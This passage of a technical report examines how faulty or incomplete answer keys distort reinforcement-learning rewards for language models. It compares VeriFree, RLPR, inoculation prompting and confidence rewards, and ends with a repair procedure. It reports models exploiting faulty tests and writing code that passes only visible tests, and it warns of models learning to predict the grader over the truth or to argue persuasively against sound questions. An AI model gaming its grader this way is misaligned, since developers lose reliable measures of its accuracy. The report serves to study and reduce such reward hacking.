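Some methods remove the checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriFree, in which the model writes its reasoning and the program then inserts the reference answer. The reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer after its own reasoning.

If exactly one string is correct, this equals the average reward from exact matching, because only the reference answer is rewarded. VeriFree calculates this average directly instead of sampling an answer, which makes the updates less noisy. On a broad test of academic knowledge, VeriFree raised a small model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, while training with a separate checking model raised it to 47.0%.

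The method still favours the reference answer over other correct answers. Suppose the answer key lists only Switzerland. Reasoning that correctly lists all three countries and leaves them equally likely earns 0.33. Reasoning that settles on Switzerland as the country the author probably had in mind might earn 0.95. Reasoning that correctly arrives at Belgium earns close to 0, the same as reasoning that arrives at Austria, which is wrong.

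A false reference answer causes a further problem because VeriFree trains the model directly on the stored answer, weighted by that answer's probability, even if none of the attempts contained it. Training would therefore slightly raise the probability of "Austria" whenever that probability was above zero.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so the reward depends less on one unlikely token. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but changes the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the model earns reward only for reasoning that makes the answer more likely.

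Across seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for rule-based RLVR and 49.4% for VeriFree. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's finding that the probability reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for rules and 69% for a checking model. This is good evidence that the probability reward handles different wordings better. But the subtraction doesn't help with alternative correct answers, because reasoning that leads to Belgium makes Switzerland less likely and so gets a reward of 0.

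Zhang, Ding and colleagues consider both methods unsuitable for creative writing and subjective questions because they rely on a unique correct answer. Zhou and colleagues report that one reference answer is enough to teach strong reasoning even when other answers are valid. That may be true, but accuracy on tests with one stored answer per question can't show whether the model still gives the other valid answers.

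### Telling the model what the key wants

If a developer can't repair the key, they can explain in the prompt what it rewards. For example, they might write, "This quiz stores one answer per question. Where several are correct, give the one its author is most likely to have stored." The model would still learn to predict authors' choices, but perhaps only when asked to. If the key contains errors, the developer could add that some stored answers are false, so that a model answering "Austria" is reporting what the key contains instead of making a claim about geography.

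This resembles inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly requests an unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. Two groups published experiments under that name in October 2025. Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction that it always speaks Spanish. When later prompted without the instruction, it used capitals but still replied in English. Wichers and colleagues trained models on programs that worked only for the visible tests, using prompts that requested such programs. The models wrote fewer of them when the prompts didn't request them.

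Both groups trained models to imitate examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The researchers told the model that exploiting the faulty tests was acceptable. It still exploited them, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

Two of these experiments used software tests, which act as a key, so they are relevant to false positives. None of the three used a key that omitted correct answers, and a model might not separate "what this key stores" from "what is true" as neatly as it separated Spanish from capital letters. Prompts about the key could also give the model more practice at reasoning about its grader. A developer who tries this should measure the grader gap afterwards and check that the model gives true answers without the instruction.

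### Credit for uncertainty and for disputing the question

A reward can give the model a reason to admit uncertainty. In one method that Puri and colleagues build on, the model states a confidence *q* along with its answer and earns

reward = (1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0) − (*q* − the same 1 or 0)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If "Switzerland" has a 60% chance of matching the key, a model that states 100% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average. Stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest average reward possible for that answer.

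On the medical cases, this reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 34 percentage points to 2. When the key omits correct answers, though, the model learns to report the probability that an answer is in the key, which can be lower than the probability that it is correct. A reader who sees "Belgium, 30% confidence" would think that Belgium might not border France, even though the model may assign that fact a probability near 100%.

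*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for ranking confidence correctly across questions, so that a model can answer those it is likely to get right and decline the rest. Removing this reward hurt performance most, while removing the Brier score changed little. With an incomplete key, such a model would learn to decline questions that have many correct answers. If a model gives only true answers to a question but has learned low confidence in all of them, a developer could take this as a warning that the key may be missing some.

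None of these rewards credits a model for pointing out that a question is faulty. The model doesn't see the key, so it can't dispute a particular entry, but it could reply, for example, that the question has three correct answers and name them. A reviewer who also hasn't seen the key would then judge the objection. If an upheld objection earned 1 point and a rejected one lost 1, objecting would have a positive expected reward only when the objection had more than an even chance of being upheld.

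One ruling can apply to every later attempt at the same question, which reduces the amount of reviewing. The main risk is that the model learns to write persuasive objections to sound questions, especially if the reviewer is a language model. People should therefore check a random sample of the upheld disputes.

### A procedure for 1,000 questions

We now assume that experts check all 1,000 questions from the earlier audit example and confirm the estimates: 47 wrong keys, 46 unclear questions, 107 questions with several correct answers and 800 sound ones.

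The developer deals with the wrong answer keys first, because a search for alternative answers that relies on them will discard good attempts. Two experts work out each answer independently, and the developer drops the question if they can't agree. Someone then rewrites the unclear questions, and experts check them again. If a rewritten question still has several correct answers, the developer treats it like the other questions that do.

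For questions with several answers, the best repair depends on whether anyone can list them all. The developer stores every answer if the list is short. If the list is long but a program can test an answer, as with "Name a prime number between 1,000 and 2,000", a rule replaces the list. The remaining questions need a rubric and a judge, and the developer keeps them only if the judge rejects false answers and empty responses reliably. With invented counts, the result might be:

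| Question | Number | Repair | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 47 | Correct the entry | 40 | 7 |
| Unclear | 46 | Rewrite it with one meaning | 36 | 10 |
| Several answers, short list | 70 | Store them all | 70 | 0 |
| Several answers, program can test them | 15 | Replace the list with a rule | 15 | 0 |
| Several answers, only a judge can assess them | 22 | Write a rubric and test the judge | 12 | 10 |
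| Sound | 800 | Add a second checker for other wordings | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 973 | 27 |

We can estimate how much this reduces the incentive to predict authors by leaving out the unclear questions and assuming that each of the 107 questions has three correct answers, only one of which is in the key. With the original key, a model that picks a correct answer at random earns about 36 points on those questions, and one that perfectly predicts the author earns 107. Predicting the author also earns 47 points on questions where the key is wrong and a correct answer earns nothing. The total advantage of predicting the author is about 118 points. If the repairs fix nine tenths of these faults, it falls to about 12.

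The developer must then decide whether each question with several correct answers should ask for one or all of them. If users need only one country, the question can ask for one and the grader can accept any on the list. If they need all of them, the question should ask for all, the reward should use F1, and the developer should test α on a small run. The developer also keeps about 20 of these questions out of training to check whether the trained model still gives different true answers.

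During training, people regularly review a sample of the answers the grader rejects and some that it accepts. If the model answers the original border question with "the Netherlands" and explains the border on Saint Martin, the developer can add that answer to the key or put "in Europe" in the question before the next pass through the data.
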